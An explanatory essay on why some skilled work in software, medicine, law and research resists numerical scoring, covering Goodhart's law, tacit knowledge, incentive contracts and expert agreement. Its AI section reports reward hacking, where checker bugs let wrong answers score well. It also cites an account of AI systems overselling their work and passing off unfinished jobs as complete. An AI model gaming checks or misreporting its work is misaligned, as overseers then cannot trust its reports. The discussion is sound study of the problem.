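# Which parts of skilled work resist being written down as a numerical goal

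## Numerical goals, tacit skill and checkable work

People can score only some parts of skilled work such as programming, medicine, law and scientific research. A programmer can check whether a program passes its tests, and a hospital can count the patients who die within thirty days of an operation. No comparable number exists for a lawyer's advice to settle a case or a scientist's choice of the problem to spend the next five years on, although colleagues will readily say that some lawyers and scientists choose better than others. This difference has long mattered to anyone who pays, promotes or audits professionals. It now also matters for artificial intelligence (AI), because developers improve AI systems largely by letting them practise on tasks that are scored.

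### Scores and what they stand for

A numerical goal is a number that people compute by a stated procedure and want to rise as the work improves, for example the share of its tests that a program passes. A senior engineer's remark that the same program is "about a seven" doesn't count, because nobody else could repeat the procedure and expect to get seven.

Nearly every numerical goal in professional life is a proxy for the quality people care about, and can diverge from it. Citation counts are a familiar example in research. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) cites earlier work showing that these counts reflect author and laboratory visibility, journal prestige and network effects more than research quality. In software, passing tests is a proxy for whether the code serves its users and whether the next engineer can safely change it.

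A checkable task, often called a "verifiable task" in the literature, is one whose result people can confirm quickly, cheaply and reliably. Checking a finished sudoku, for example, takes a moment, far less time than solving it. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei names five properties that make a task checkable for the purpose of training AI: everyone agrees on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result of a check closely matches the solution's real quality, and solutions are easy to rank from better to worse. A numerical goal does not guarantee any of these properties. Five-year survival after cancer surgery, for example, is a clear numerical measure, but surgeons must wait five years for the result.

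A task is hard to check if it lacks clear criteria or if its success is slow or costly to confirm. In the narrow sense, a hard-to-check task is fuzzy if human judgement of it is also systematically flawed. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) instead calls any task without clear criteria fuzzy, even one as easy as saying whether a picture contains a bus. It calls the narrow class "hard-to-supervise" and includes the steering of a whole body of research in that class.

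People often score work that is hard to check with a rubric, a written list of weighted criteria. Someone grading a lawyer's review of a contract might give three points for noticing that the client's liability has no cap, two for noticing that the termination clause is missing, and one for explaining the review's findings in plain language. If vₖ is 1 when the work meets criterion k and 0 otherwise, and wₖ is that criterion's weight, the score is Σwₖvₖ / Σwₖ. A review that catches the liability problem and explains it plainly, but misses the termination clause, gets 4/6. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) uses this kind of checklist to train AI. A model writes yes-or-no criteria for each request, each criterion is then judged separately, and an answer that meets some of them earns partial credit. This gives more information than a single pass or fail, but it leaves open who chose the criteria and whether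 the quality of a contract review can be found by adding up separate points.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to lose its link with quality once people or machines are rewarded for raising it. The British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". *Embedded Agency* (2019) repeats a division of the law into four mechanisms, which citation counts can illustrate. A university that hires the most cited applicants will get some who were merely lucky (regressional). Far beyond the usual range of counts, citations may relate to quality differently, because everyone cites certain papers out of habit (extremal). Good work attracts citations, but raising a paper's citation count does not improve the work (causal). Applicants who know the hiring rule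 can also agree to cite one another (adversarial).

How much damage this does is partly a mathematical question. Let G be the true goal, M the measure and ξ the discrepancy between them, so that G = M + ξ. Optimising the measure means keeping only work for which M exceeds a threshold, then raising the threshold. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the distribution of ξ. Roughly, if enormous discrepancies are more common than enormous merit, the top-ranked work got there mostly through the discrepancy. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) also describes a benign case, in which the measure stays informative however high the threshold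 and the goal rises to its maximum. The law is therefore a tendency, and need not hold when the measure is good enough.

In software, a small flaw in an automatic check can be enough to let wrong answers score well. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) examined realistic bugs in the automatic checkers that developers use in training, across mathematics, code and structured commands to other programs. Each bug made the checker accept wrong answers that followed a pattern. Simple search and reinforcement-style optimisation found those answers and produced behaviour with high reward and low correctness. This is usually called reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing the intended work.

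### Tacit skill and missing scores

Tacit knowledge is skill that a person can use but cannot fully put into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi summed it up by saying that we know more than we can tell. Whether work depends on tacit skill is separate from whether it can be scored, and all four combinations occur.

| | The result has an agreed score | The result has no agreed score |
|---|---|---|
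| **People can state the method** | Adding two numbers | Holding a fair hearing |
| **People cannot fully state the method** | Playing Go, recognising a face | Choosing a research problem |

Strong players of the board game Go often cannot say why a move is right, and hardly anyone can explain how they recognize a cousin in a crowd. Yet the results of both skills can be checked, since a game of Go ends with a winner and a face in a photograph belongs to a particular person. This was enough for computers to become very good at both without anyone first writing the skill down. O'Reilly's *Software 2.0 Means Verifiable AI* relays the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's point that traditional software easily automates what people can specify, while newer, trained software easily automates what they can verify.

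A fair hearing is the reverse case, which people overlook more often. The method is written down, but that does not produce a score for the result. The rules require that each side have notice of the case against it, a chance to answer and a decision-maker with no stake in the outcome. An auditor could confirm that every rule was followed, and two experienced lawyers could still disagree about whether the hearing was fair, perhaps because the judge cut one witness short or listened with a mind already made up.

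Choosing a research problem has neither. *How to choose a good scientific problem* (2009) notes that scientists rarely discuss the subject explicitly and expect newcomers to work it out alone or by watching their teachers. It adds that substitutes fill the gap, such as picking whatever will yield a paper in a valued journal, which is a proxy.

Problem choice is one part of what researchers call research taste, the skill of choosing which problems, experiments and interpretations are worth pursuing before the results are in. Several groups tried to measure research taste in AI in late 2026. Their measures are sensible, but none of them scores how well a problem was chosen. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, include picking interesting problems in their definition of taste, but they fix the problem in advance and score how efficiently a model designs and interprets experiments on it.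 On their scale, a model that matches the expert's score with half the serial computing has twice the taste. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares AI systems' ideas with what a research community went on to pursue, and warns that a close match does not prove scientific merit. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs* likewise uses the directions that human authors actually took as the right answers to its 80 two-way choices.

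Even careful work sometimes conflates being tacit with being hard to check. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) sorts tasks by the cost of automating them and the cost of verifying the result, and calls the tasks where neither is feasible the "Pure Tacit Zone". The two costs are distinct, but the label suggests that tasks belong in this zone because they are tacit. Skill at Go has always been tacit, yet Go never belonged there because the result of a game is easy to check.

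### Why a score may be missing

If the obstacle is not that people can't put their skill into words, it may be one of two broad problems described in *benchmarking real work*, an essay on testing AI. Either nobody is clear what the goal is, or the goal is clear but it is hard to tell whether the work achieved it. Six more specific reasons come up across the professions.

1. The outcome arrives late. A compiler reports an error in milliseconds, while a venture capital investment takes years to show its worth. Catalini and colleagues model the cost of verification as the expert's wage, times the delay before the truth appears, divided by the expert's experience. Experience helps because a seasoned judge can foresee some outcomes without waiting for them, although such a judge also charges more.
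2. The outcome cannot be traced to one decision. A lawyer makes hundreds of choices in a trial, and winning it says little about any one of them.
3. Nobody observes the comparison case. When a client settles, the trial never takes place, so the verdict that would show whether settling was wise does not exist.
4. Experts disagree about what is good. Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, arrange tasks along a line that starts at code that compiles and ends at contested professional judgement, with the outcomes of psychotherapy as their example.
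5. The goal takes shape during the work. Exploratory research is like this, and so is much strategy writing. A rubric drawn up on the first day would grade the wrong thing.
6. Checking costs as much as doing. Following someone else's data-processing code closely enough to trust it can take as long as writing it afresh, as Wei points out, and fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing one.

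These problems overlap, and one decision can have all of them. One example is judging whether a doctor was right not to order a cardiac scan for a patient who complains of occasional chest discomfort but has a low risk of heart disease.

If the patient does have a heart attack, it may come eight years later. By then the patient will have changed diet, stopped or started various medicines and seen other doctors, so nobody can attribute the attack to what happened that one afternoon. Nobody knows what the scan would have found either, and the medical record may list the patient as free of disease. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* explains that a negative label on an untested patient may reflect the lack of a test rather than the lack of illness.

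Asking other doctors does not settle it either. *Physician payment models and cardiac imaging in patients at low cardiovascular risk*, a study from Alberta, Canada, found cardiac testing in 4.4% of low-risk patients who saw salaried internists and in 73.3% of those who saw fee-for-service cardiologists. Salaried cardiologists (18.6%) and fee-for-service internists (21.4%) fell in between. The groups may have seen somewhat different patients, so these raw rates don't isolate the effect of pay. Still, such a wide gap makes it unlikely that the doctors shared one standard for when to test.

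The aim can also change during the appointment. A patient who came for reassurance may turn out to dread a false alarm and the procedures that follow one. Properly checking the decision would require either a second doctor to take the whole history again or the scan that the first doctor was trying to avoid.

A hospital could track how often each doctor orders scans, or count heart attacks among patients the doctor sent home. But a doctor under pressure to lower the scanning rate can refuse scans to people who need them, and one under pressure to miss nothing can scan everybody. A large randomised trial would do better, because it could compare two scanning policies and show which left patients healthier on average. It still could not score the decision about an individual patient, who may differ from the average in ways the doctor noticed and the trial did not record.

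The trial does show that a task without a score can sometimes be given one. Wei notes that people can often make a task more checkable through work done in advance, such as preparing an answer key or a thorough set of test cases. How much of professional judgement could be made checkable this way is an important open question.

### Why this matters for AI

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is now a central way of training AI. A developer gives a model a problem, the model makes many attempts, and an automatic check accepts some of them. The training procedure then makes attempts like the accepted ones more likely, and the cycle repeats with the next problem. Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), describes this as practice and says it needs an environment where the model can start over, make many attempts efficiently and receive a reward.

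Training against a check strengthens the skills the check rewards. Skills it leaves out are not trained directly, and may get worse if neglecting them makes the score easier to reach. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) observes that such rewards usually capture only a narrow notion of quality. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) states that such training is useful only where a verifiable right answer exists. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) reports that training for research has mostly targeted searching the literature and running experiments, with much less attention to judging which directions deserve the effort.

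Wei turns this into a prediction, the "verifier's law", that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. His evidence is that AI has solved most of the popular benchmarks, nearly all of which are easy to check. This evidence is weaker than it looks because test-builders leave out work they can't grade, a practice *benchmarking real work* criticizes, so solved benchmarks reveal little about how AI does on everything else. One report from everyday use does fit the prediction, though it is only one experienced user's account. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AI systems overselling their work and passing off unfinished jobs as complete, mostly on larger and harder tasks that are awkward to check.

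The lack of a numerical score matters most when the work is supervising AI. Alignment research studies how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, but researchers cannot directly measure the result they most need. As Bowkis and colleagues explain, nobody can safely put a powerful system in a position to cause serious harm just to see whether it does. Researchers instead test for honesty or study weaker models, and must then judge how far the findings carry over. That judgement relies on proxy measures and is hard to check.

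Which skills in software, medicine, law and research resist scoring, and which lack an accepted score only because nobody has built one? Has AI improved mainly at work that can be scored, or have those gains carried over to work that nobody can grade? If the gains are mostly limited to scored work, how much of the judgement behind human oversight and alignment research can people safely hand to AI?

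## Theories of why some skilled work cannot be specified or scored

Philosophers and sociologists have mostly asked why people cannot write down how they do skilled work, while economists have asked what happens when an employer can measure only part of it. Until recently, the first question seemed to matter more for automation, because a programmer had to describe a task before a computer could do it. With machine learning, a computer can learn some tasks without that description.

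### Skill that people cannot put into words

Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, argues that people cannot tell all they know because they know some things only by relying on them while attending to something else. He can ride a bicycle, for example, but this does not mean he can tell anyone how he keeps his balance. Similarly, a reader relies on the letters while attending to what a sentence means, and loses track of the meaning when staring at a single letter. Instructions can list only what the speaker can attend to directly, so they leave out much of what the skill relies on. If Polanyi is right, a beginner with only a manual will struggle however good the manual is, and will need to spend time with someone who already has the skill.

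In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) reports that nobody he interviewed had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, although several had tried and there was plenty to read. A Canadian defence laboratory had announced this type of gas laser, which runs at atmospheric pressure, early in 1970. By the summer of 1971 seven British laboratories had built one or were trying to, and Collins interviewed people at all of them, and later at five laboratories in North America. The laboratories that succeeded relied on visits, telephone calls and people changing jobs, but even these were often not enough. One British group built what it believed was an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to work, and gave up.

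Part of the trouble was that successful laser builders did not know which details mattered. One laboratory passed on a set of equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A second laboratory found the machining impossible. A third filed the shapes roughly from templates, and an American laboratory used lengths of aluminium banister rail, both with complete success. Other details were vital, but nobody mentioned them. In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins explains that the wire from a large capacitor to the top electrode had to be short, because a long one had too much inductance (it resisted the sudden rush of current). Anyone who had visited a working laser would have copied the frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode, but someone working from a circuit diagram naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench.

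But the length of a wire can be stated in one sentence once somebody has noticed that it matters. Some scientists also withheld information. One at the Canadian laboratory told Collins that articles prove their authors succeeded but don't enable anyone else to do the same, and others answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. Secrecy and ignorance would explain many of the failures, so they are weaker evidence for Polanyi's view than they first appear.

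Questioning can also help experts describe knowledge they could not explain at first. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) recounts a study of nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could spot babies with life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses could not say how. Researchers then asked them about particular incidents and identified a range of cues, some of them missing from the medical literature and a few the opposite of the signs in adults. The cues went into a training programme for new nurses.

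Collins later dealt with this problem by dividing tacit knowledge into three kinds. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could tell but don't, because they want to keep it secret or don't realise the other person needs it. Somatic tacit knowledge depends on the body. A physicist can write equations for balancing a bicycle, but no rider could use them in time. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and people acquire it by living there, which is how they learn when a joke will offend. Taber (2013), reviewing Collins's 2010 book on these distinctions, explains that individuals draw on knowledge held by the society around them. The wire belongs under relational knowledge, and so do most of the nurses' cues. A patient interviewer could record relational knowledge and a good physiologist could describe somatic knowledge, but neither would be able to write down the collective kind.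 Collins's claim about collective knowledge is harder to assess than it was in 2010, because language models have picked up a good deal of social habit from text without living in any society.

The laser was still easy to score, which is partly why Collins chose it: it either worked or did not.

### What machine learning did to the argument

In *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014), the economist David Autor uses Polanyi's observation to predict which work computers will do. He points out that a programmer must understand every step of a task before writing the steps down, but people do many things whose steps they cannot state, such as cracking an egg on the edge of a bowl, writing a persuasive paragraph and developing a hypothesis. He therefore expects computers to take over work that follows explicit rules, such as bookkeeping, but not work that needs judgement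 or manual dexterity.

Rule-following jobs were mostly in the middle of the pay scale, so Autor expected employment to grow at both ends, and it had. Sales, office, production and operative jobs fell from 60% of American employment in 1979 to 46% in 2012. Between 1993 and 2010, the share of middle-wage jobs also fell in all sixteen European Union countries he examined. This pattern fits the theory, though Autor lists trade, offshoring and weaker unions among the other causes.

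The argument's weak premise was that somebody has to state the rule. Autor saw this at the time and gave the example of recognising a chair. If a programmer defines a chair as something with legs, a seat and a back, the program will miss chairs without legs, but a looser definition will let in tables. Machine learning makes what Autor calls an "end-run" around this difficulty. Engineers collect many pictures that people have labelled, and the system works out statistically which features go with the label, so nobody has to define a chair.

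In 2014 Autor described computer scientists as divided on how far trained systems would go. Sceptics suspected that these systems would be right on average but miss the important exceptions. They reasoned that a chair is something made for sitting on, which a system that sees only pictures might never work out. Their doubt now looks weaker for several of Autor's own examples, including writing a persuasive paragraph, which language models now do routinely.

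Models could learn to do this because people supplied an enormous number of examples and then scored the models' attempts. This new requirement limits different tasks from the old one. People agree about which objects are chairs, so those labels are easy to collect and mostly right. If a developer trained a model on ten thousand letters in which lawyers advised clients to settle or fight on, the model would learn what lawyers tend to advise, but the letters would not show which advice was good.

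A model that copies experts can still outperform them. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1970 study by the psychologist Lewis Goldberg, in which 29 clinicians judged from personality test profiles whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg fitted a simple statistical model to each clinician's judgements, then compared the two on new cases. The model was almost always more accurate than the clinician it copied, because it removed the inconsistency in that person's judgements. An AI trained on the lawyers' letters might likewise give steadier advice than the lawyers. But Goldberg could tell that the models were more accurate only because each of the 861 patients had an independent diagnosis. The letters have no equivalent check, and if most of the lawyers were too inclined to settle, the AI would be too.

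So Autor's inference survives in a narrower form, for skills that come with neither good examples nor a score.

### Paying for the part that can be counted

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991), the standard economic treatment of partly measured work, discusses a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to stop encouraging curiosity, creative thinking and good writing and to teach whatever was on the test instead, and argued that a flat salary would be better.

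Holmstrom and Milgrom show when opponents of incentive pay are right. In their clearest example, a homeowner can measure whether a renovation finishes on time, but not whether the builder takes care and gives helpful advice. They assume that the more time the builder gives to one duty, the harder it is to give time to the other, and that a punctual job done without care is worth nothing. They also assume that the builder does not mind working up to a point, and will do that much for a fixed wage.

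Under those assumptions the best bonus for punctuality is zero. With any positive bonus, the builder earns more from an hour spent on the schedule than from an hour of care, so the builder stops taking care and the job becomes worthless. A penalty for punctuality only makes the builder ignore the schedule. With a flat wage the builder has no reason to favour either duty and is willing to divide the time as the homeowner wishes. This holds even if the builder is indifferent to financial risk, whereas economists had usually explained weak incentives by workers' dislike of uncertain pay.

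Zero is the result of some extreme assumptions. In a more general version the best bonus has the same sign as

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

where B₁ is the value of a little more of the measured duty, B₂ is the value of a little more of the unmeasured one, and the ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is how much unmeasured effort the worker drops for each extra unit of measured effort. The expression is just the gain minus what it displaces. If the two duties help each other, the ratio is negative and the case for a bonus gets stronger. A teacher who has drilled grammar may find it easier to teach essay writing, for instance. Whether testing harms the rest of teaching is therefore partly a factual question about classrooms, which the theory cannot answer.

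The theory predicts that performance pay should be rare where important parts of the work are hard to measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that commercial building contracts, whose buyers can specify and monitor quality, commonly reward timely completion, while home renovation contracts seldom do. They also cite research on electronics firms, where difficulty measuring an individual's sales was the best predictor that a firm would employ its own sales staff instead of using independent agents. Both patterns fit the theory, but neither comes from a test designed to rule out other explanations.

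The case for a flat wage depends on a builder who will do decent work without a bonus. Without such a builder, the wage buys nothing. Holmstrom and Milgrom say openly that they assume some unpaid motivation. That is reasonable for teachers, doctors and researchers, but it means weak rewards are good advice only for people who already care about the work.

Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer can also gain by putting the easily measured tasks in one job, with strong rewards, and the rest in another. This requires tasks that can be separated, but a doctor often diagnoses and reassures a patient in the same sentence. Chaigneau, Edmans and Sahuguet (2026), in *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers*, propose choosing managers for their preferences instead. A company that wants both profit and social impact, and can measure profit better, may benefit from appointing a manager who cares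 more about impact than its investors do. It can then reward profit strongly, because the manager's concern for impact counteracts the incentive to focus on profit.

### How much a bad measure costs

A simpler model, associated with the economist George Baker, quantifies the damage. Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, presents it for a worker with two activities. Suppose a programmer can fix reported bugs (a₁) or keep the code understandable for the next engineer (a₂). A unit of effort on bugs is worth 3 to the company and a unit on clarity is worth 4, which we write as f = (3, 4). The company counts closed bug reports, so a unit of effort on bugs adds five points to the measure and a unit on clarity adds none, which we write as g = (5, 0). Effort a = (a₁, a₂) costs the programmer ½|a|² = ½(a₁² + a₂²). The company pays a salary plus a bonus of b per point.

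1. The programmer chooses a to maximise b(g·a) − ½|a|², and the answer is a = bg. Effort follows the measure, in proportion to the bonus.
2. The surplus, meaning value minus the cost of effort, is f·a − ½|a|². Putting in a = bg gives b(f·g) − ½b²|g|².
3. This is largest when b = f·g / |g|², where the surplus is (f·g)² / 2|g|².
4. If the company could simply direct the effort, it would choose a = f and get the ideal surplus of ½|f|².
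5. Dividing the best available surplus by the ideal one gives (f·g)² / (|f|²|g|²), which is the squared cosine of the angle between f and g.

The cosine is 1 when the measure rewards the two activities in the same proportion as their value, and 0 when it rewards only worthless things. Here f·g is 15 and both |f| and |g| are 5, so the cosine is 0.6 and the company can get at most 36% of the ideal.

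| | Effort on bugs | Effort on clarity | Value | Cost of effort | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 3 | 4 | 25 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Bonus of 0.6 (the best) | 3 | 0 | 9 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Bonus of 1 | 5 | 0 | 15 | 12.5 | 2.5 |
| Bonus of 1.2 | 6 | 0 | 18 | 18 | 0 |

The value column keeps rising as the surplus disappears, so a manager who looked only at output would conclude that each increase in the bonus had worked. The surplus disappears because the company has to pay for the programmer's effort through the salary.

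The programmer in this example put no effort into clarity to begin with, so the bonus does not draw any away. Gibbons points out that the model leaves out competition for the worker's attention, which causes the harm in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model. Both problems would probably arise with a real programmer who took some pride in clear code.

Small changes to the measure make a large difference. If the company gave five points per unit of effort on either activity, it would still have the relative values wrong, but the best bonus would capture 98% of the ideal surplus. A crude measure of the neglected work is worth far more here than a perfect count of bug reports. Reward hacking, in its simplest form, adds a third activity, such as closing the same bug report twice, that earns points but is worth nothing. If the original measure also gave five points per unit of effort on this activity,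 the best possible share of the ideal surplus would fall from 36% to 18%, and the bonus of 0.6 that used to be best would yield no surplus.

In Baker's model, a measure can correlate with what people value and still be a poor basis for rewards, even though people tend to look for that correlation when choosing one. Gibbons gives the example of a division's accounting earnings and its company's share price. The two may move together because both follow the business cycle, but earnings reflect only short-run decisions, so a manager paid on earnings will neglect the long run however strong the correlation was. Similarly, an AI training score may agree well with experts on existing work and still be a poor goal for training.

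Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, describes a measure by both its distortion and the risk its noise puts on the worker. A more serious limitation for professional work is that the calculation needs f. The programmer's managers can at least argue about what clear code is worth. But if two senior lawyers disagree about what good advice should achieve for a client, there is no single f, and nobody can calculate the angle between the measure and an unsettled goal.

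Employers often supplement a numerical measure with someone's judgment, which helps only if that judgment is good. Gibbons gives the example of Lincoln Electric, a manufacturer famous for paying by the piece. Even there, about half of a worker's pay is a bonus based on the supervisor's view of the worker's cooperation, innovation and dependability.

### When expert judgement deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein approached expert intuition from opposite sides. Klein had spent years studying fire commanders who made good decisions in seconds, while Kahneman had spent years showing that confident professionals were wrong. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed. They concluded that expert intuition deserves trust only when the situation contains regular cues to what will happen next and the expert has had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with prompt, clear feedback.

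Chess meets both conditions because its rules never change and players soon see the consequences of a bad move. After about a decade of serious play, a master can recognise an estimated 50,000 to 100,000 patterns. Fire commanders do well for similar reasons. Klein found that they usually considered a single course of action, imagined carrying it out, and changed it only if they saw a problem.

Kahneman's early job as a psychologist in the Israeli army did not meet the conditions for reliable intuition. He assessed candidates for officer training, and felt strongly that he could tell from the tests and an interview who would do well. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no validity, but his confidence in each new case hardly changed. Kahneman and Klein conclude that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy.

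The delays and unseen alternatives that leave so much work without a score also deprive experts of feedback. A lawyer who settles too readily never sees the verdicts those clients would have won, and can repeat the mistake for thirty years while feeling more experienced each year. If Kahneman and Klein are right, people may be worst at judging some of the work they would most like to leave to human judgement.

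Work without a numerical score can still provide feedback. A fire commander can see the fire spread, and colleagues can say that it would have spread less with someone else in charge. Much unscored professional work provides this kind of feedback in some parts but not in others. A barrister learns within seconds whether a question has unsettled a witness, but may never learn whether calling the witness was wise. On Kahneman and Klein's account, the barrister's instincts about the question are more trustworthy than the decision to call the witness.

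The psychologist Paul Meehl's 1954 review covered about twenty studies that compared simple statistical formulas with human judges, mostly clinical psychologists, and the formulas did better in almost all of them. Researchers can make such a comparison only when they know the right answers, such as which patients relapsed, so all of this evidence comes from work that somebody could score. It is reasonable to infer from the theory that judgement is poor where no score exists, but so far this is only an inference. Without a score, researchers usually identify experts by asking their colleagues, and Kahneman and Klein accept this only when there is some evidence that the colleagues' opinion reflects real success.

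### AI goals as incomplete contracts

A reward function scores an AI system's behaviour during training. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare the reward function to an employment contract. Economists call a contract complete if it states what each side must do in every possible circumstance. Contracts between people are usually, and perhaps always, incomplete, because nobody can foresee everything. *Learning from Learning Machines* (2020), which discusses the comparison, adds that contracts written to cover every contingency end up complex and strange.

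People manage with incomplete contracts because norms and institutions outside the contract fill the gaps. Suppose a law firm pays a junior lawyer a bonus for each motion won, and the lawyer finds a memo that damages the client's case and that the rules require the firm to disclose. The employment contract does not mention the memo, but the lawyer knows that courts punish concealment, that the profession forbids it and that the partners would be appalled. An AI system trained only to win motions has a similar incentive to win but none of these other constraints. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore propose research into AI that can use the surrounding norms and institutions to fill gaps in its instructions, as the junior lawyer does.

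If they are right, designers will never finish the job by adding a penalty for each fault they discover, because the next fault will appear in a situation they had not thought of. This difficulty differs from Polanyi's because the designers may be able to say what they want in any case put to them and still be unable to list the cases in advance.

The comparison is weakest on motivation. A crooked lawyer knows the disclosure rules at least as well as an honest one. Courts and professional bodies keep people in line partly because people fear losing their licence, and it is far from clear what would do the same for an AI system. Holmstrom and Milgrom's flat wage also depends on motivation. It works because the builder is willing to follow the homeowner's wishes when no bonus rewards doing otherwise, and alignment researchers are still trying to produce that willingness in AI.

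Norms also need interpreting. Experienced lawyers will argue over whether a particular memo falls under the duty to disclose, and anyone training an AI system to make such judgments has to decide whose answer to reward.

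## How far experts agree when they judge the same work

If experienced professionals nearly always agreed, it would hardly matter whose answers an AI system learned from. Researchers can test whether they do by having several qualified people independently judge the same paper, medical chart, court case or piece of code. Such a study shows how much the verdict depends on who gives it, but not whose verdict is right.

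### Correcting for chance

Two people tossing coins would agree about half the time, so a raw rate of agreement makes judges look better than they are. The usual correction is a statistic called Cohen's kappa.

*Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible* (Klein, Rennenberg and colleagues, 2018) describes a study in which a Dutch hospital's review committee reviewed the records of 50 patients who had died there a second time, without access to its earlier verdicts. The committee first judged whether each patient had suffered an adverse event, meaning disability or death unintentionally caused by care or a failure of care.

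| | Second review: no event | Second review: event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First review: no event** | 19 | 6 | 25 |
| **First review: event** | 3 | 22 | 25 |
| **Total** | 22 | 28 | 50 |

The two reviews agreed on 19 + 22 = 41 records, or 82%. Now suppose that each review had given out the same numbers of verdicts at random. Both would say "no event" with probability 25/50 × 22/50 = 0.22, and both would say "event" with probability 25/50 × 28/50 = 0.28, so they would agree half the time by luck. Kappa is the share of the remaining gap that the reviewers actually closed:

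κ = (0.82 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.64

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

Correcting for chance can greatly reduce measured agreement. *The incidence of avoidable healthcare-associated harm in prisons in England* (McFadzean, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reports that pairs of general practitioners agreed 92.9% of the time on whether a record showed avoidable harm, but kappa, which corrects for chance, was only 0.12. Most records showed no such harm, so two doctors who almost always answered "no" would agree on nearly every record, even without reading it. The reported figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 92% agreement. However, when one answer is very common, a handful of disagreements can lower kappa sharply, so it should be reported with the raw counts.

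### Two committees for the same paper

The best evidence on how far experts agree about research comes from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, which has twice sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. The committees judged the merit of finished papers, which should be easier than choosing a research problem because the results are already known.

In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), Cortes and Lawrence revisit the 2014 experiment, which they ran as the conference's chairs. In *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023), Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues describe the larger 2021 version, in which the committees did not know that anyone else was reviewing the same paper.

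| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers reviewed twice | 166 | 882 |
| Accepted by both committees | 22 | 99 |
| Accepted by only one | 43 | 203 |
| Accepted by neither | 101 | 580 |
| Conflicting decisions | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Accepted papers the other committee turned down | 49% | 51% |

If the conference had rerun its review with different people, about half of the list of accepted papers would have been different. Kappa was about a third in both years. Beygelzimer and colleagues describe the 2021 kappa as a 35% improvement over random decisions.

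The 23.0% disagreement rate is slightly low because it counts as agreements 118 papers that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews. Without those papers, the rate is 26.6%. However, some authors wrote a careful reply only for the copy with better scores, which may have made the two decisions more likely to differ.

According to Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, the two NeurIPS experiments are still the only direct measurements of how often two committees disagree about the same paper. Huang instead fitted a statistical model to the public reviews of ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, from 2017 to 2025, and used it to simulate two independent committees for each paper. The estimated rate of conflicting decisions was 20–25%. This is probably too low, because the same method gave 21.9% for the 2021 NeurIPS setting, where the actual rate was 26.6%. Huang found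 no robust evidence that decisions had become less stable over the nine years.

Many of the conflicts were narrow. The area chairs, who recommend a decision on each paper, could mark a recommendation as one that might go up or down a grade. When Beygelzimer and colleagues treated neighbouring verdicts of that kind as consistent, the conflict rate fell from 23.0% to 16.0%. But on 24 papers, each committee was unanimous and the two committees reached opposite decisions.

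The two committees agreed least about which papers were best. They picked 29 and 25 papers for special presentation, and only 3 papers were on both lists, an 8% improvement over chance. Those choices also depended on things like how broad an audience a paper would interest. Still, Cortes and Lawrence found a similar pattern when they followed the 2014 papers for seven years. Reviewers' scores correlated weakly with later citations among rejected papers (0.22) and not significantly among accepted ones. Citations are a poor proxy for quality, and accepted papers all had fairly high scores, which makes a correlation harder to detect. Even so, reviewers seem better at spotting weak papers than at ranking strong ones.

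Asking reviewers a narrower question did not improve agreement at NeurIPS. The average quality scores of the two 2014 committees had a correlation of 0.55. When reviewers answered a simpler question, whether the work might have a major impact on part of the field, the correlation was 0.27. Some of that drop may be mechanical, because a yes-or-no answer carries less information than a ten-point score. In 2021, reviewers could also flag a paper for ethics review. One committee flagged 23 of the duplicated papers and the other flagged 22, with 3 in common. Raw agreement was 96%, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was about 0.11.

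### Doctors reading the same chart

In medicine, the most studied judgment of this sort is whether better care would have prevented a patient's injury or death. The Dutch committee found this much harder to judge than whether an adverse event had happened. It rated 23 events for preventability in both rounds and gave the same answer for 15 of them. Kappa was 0.32 for preventability, compared with 0.64 for whether an adverse event had happened.

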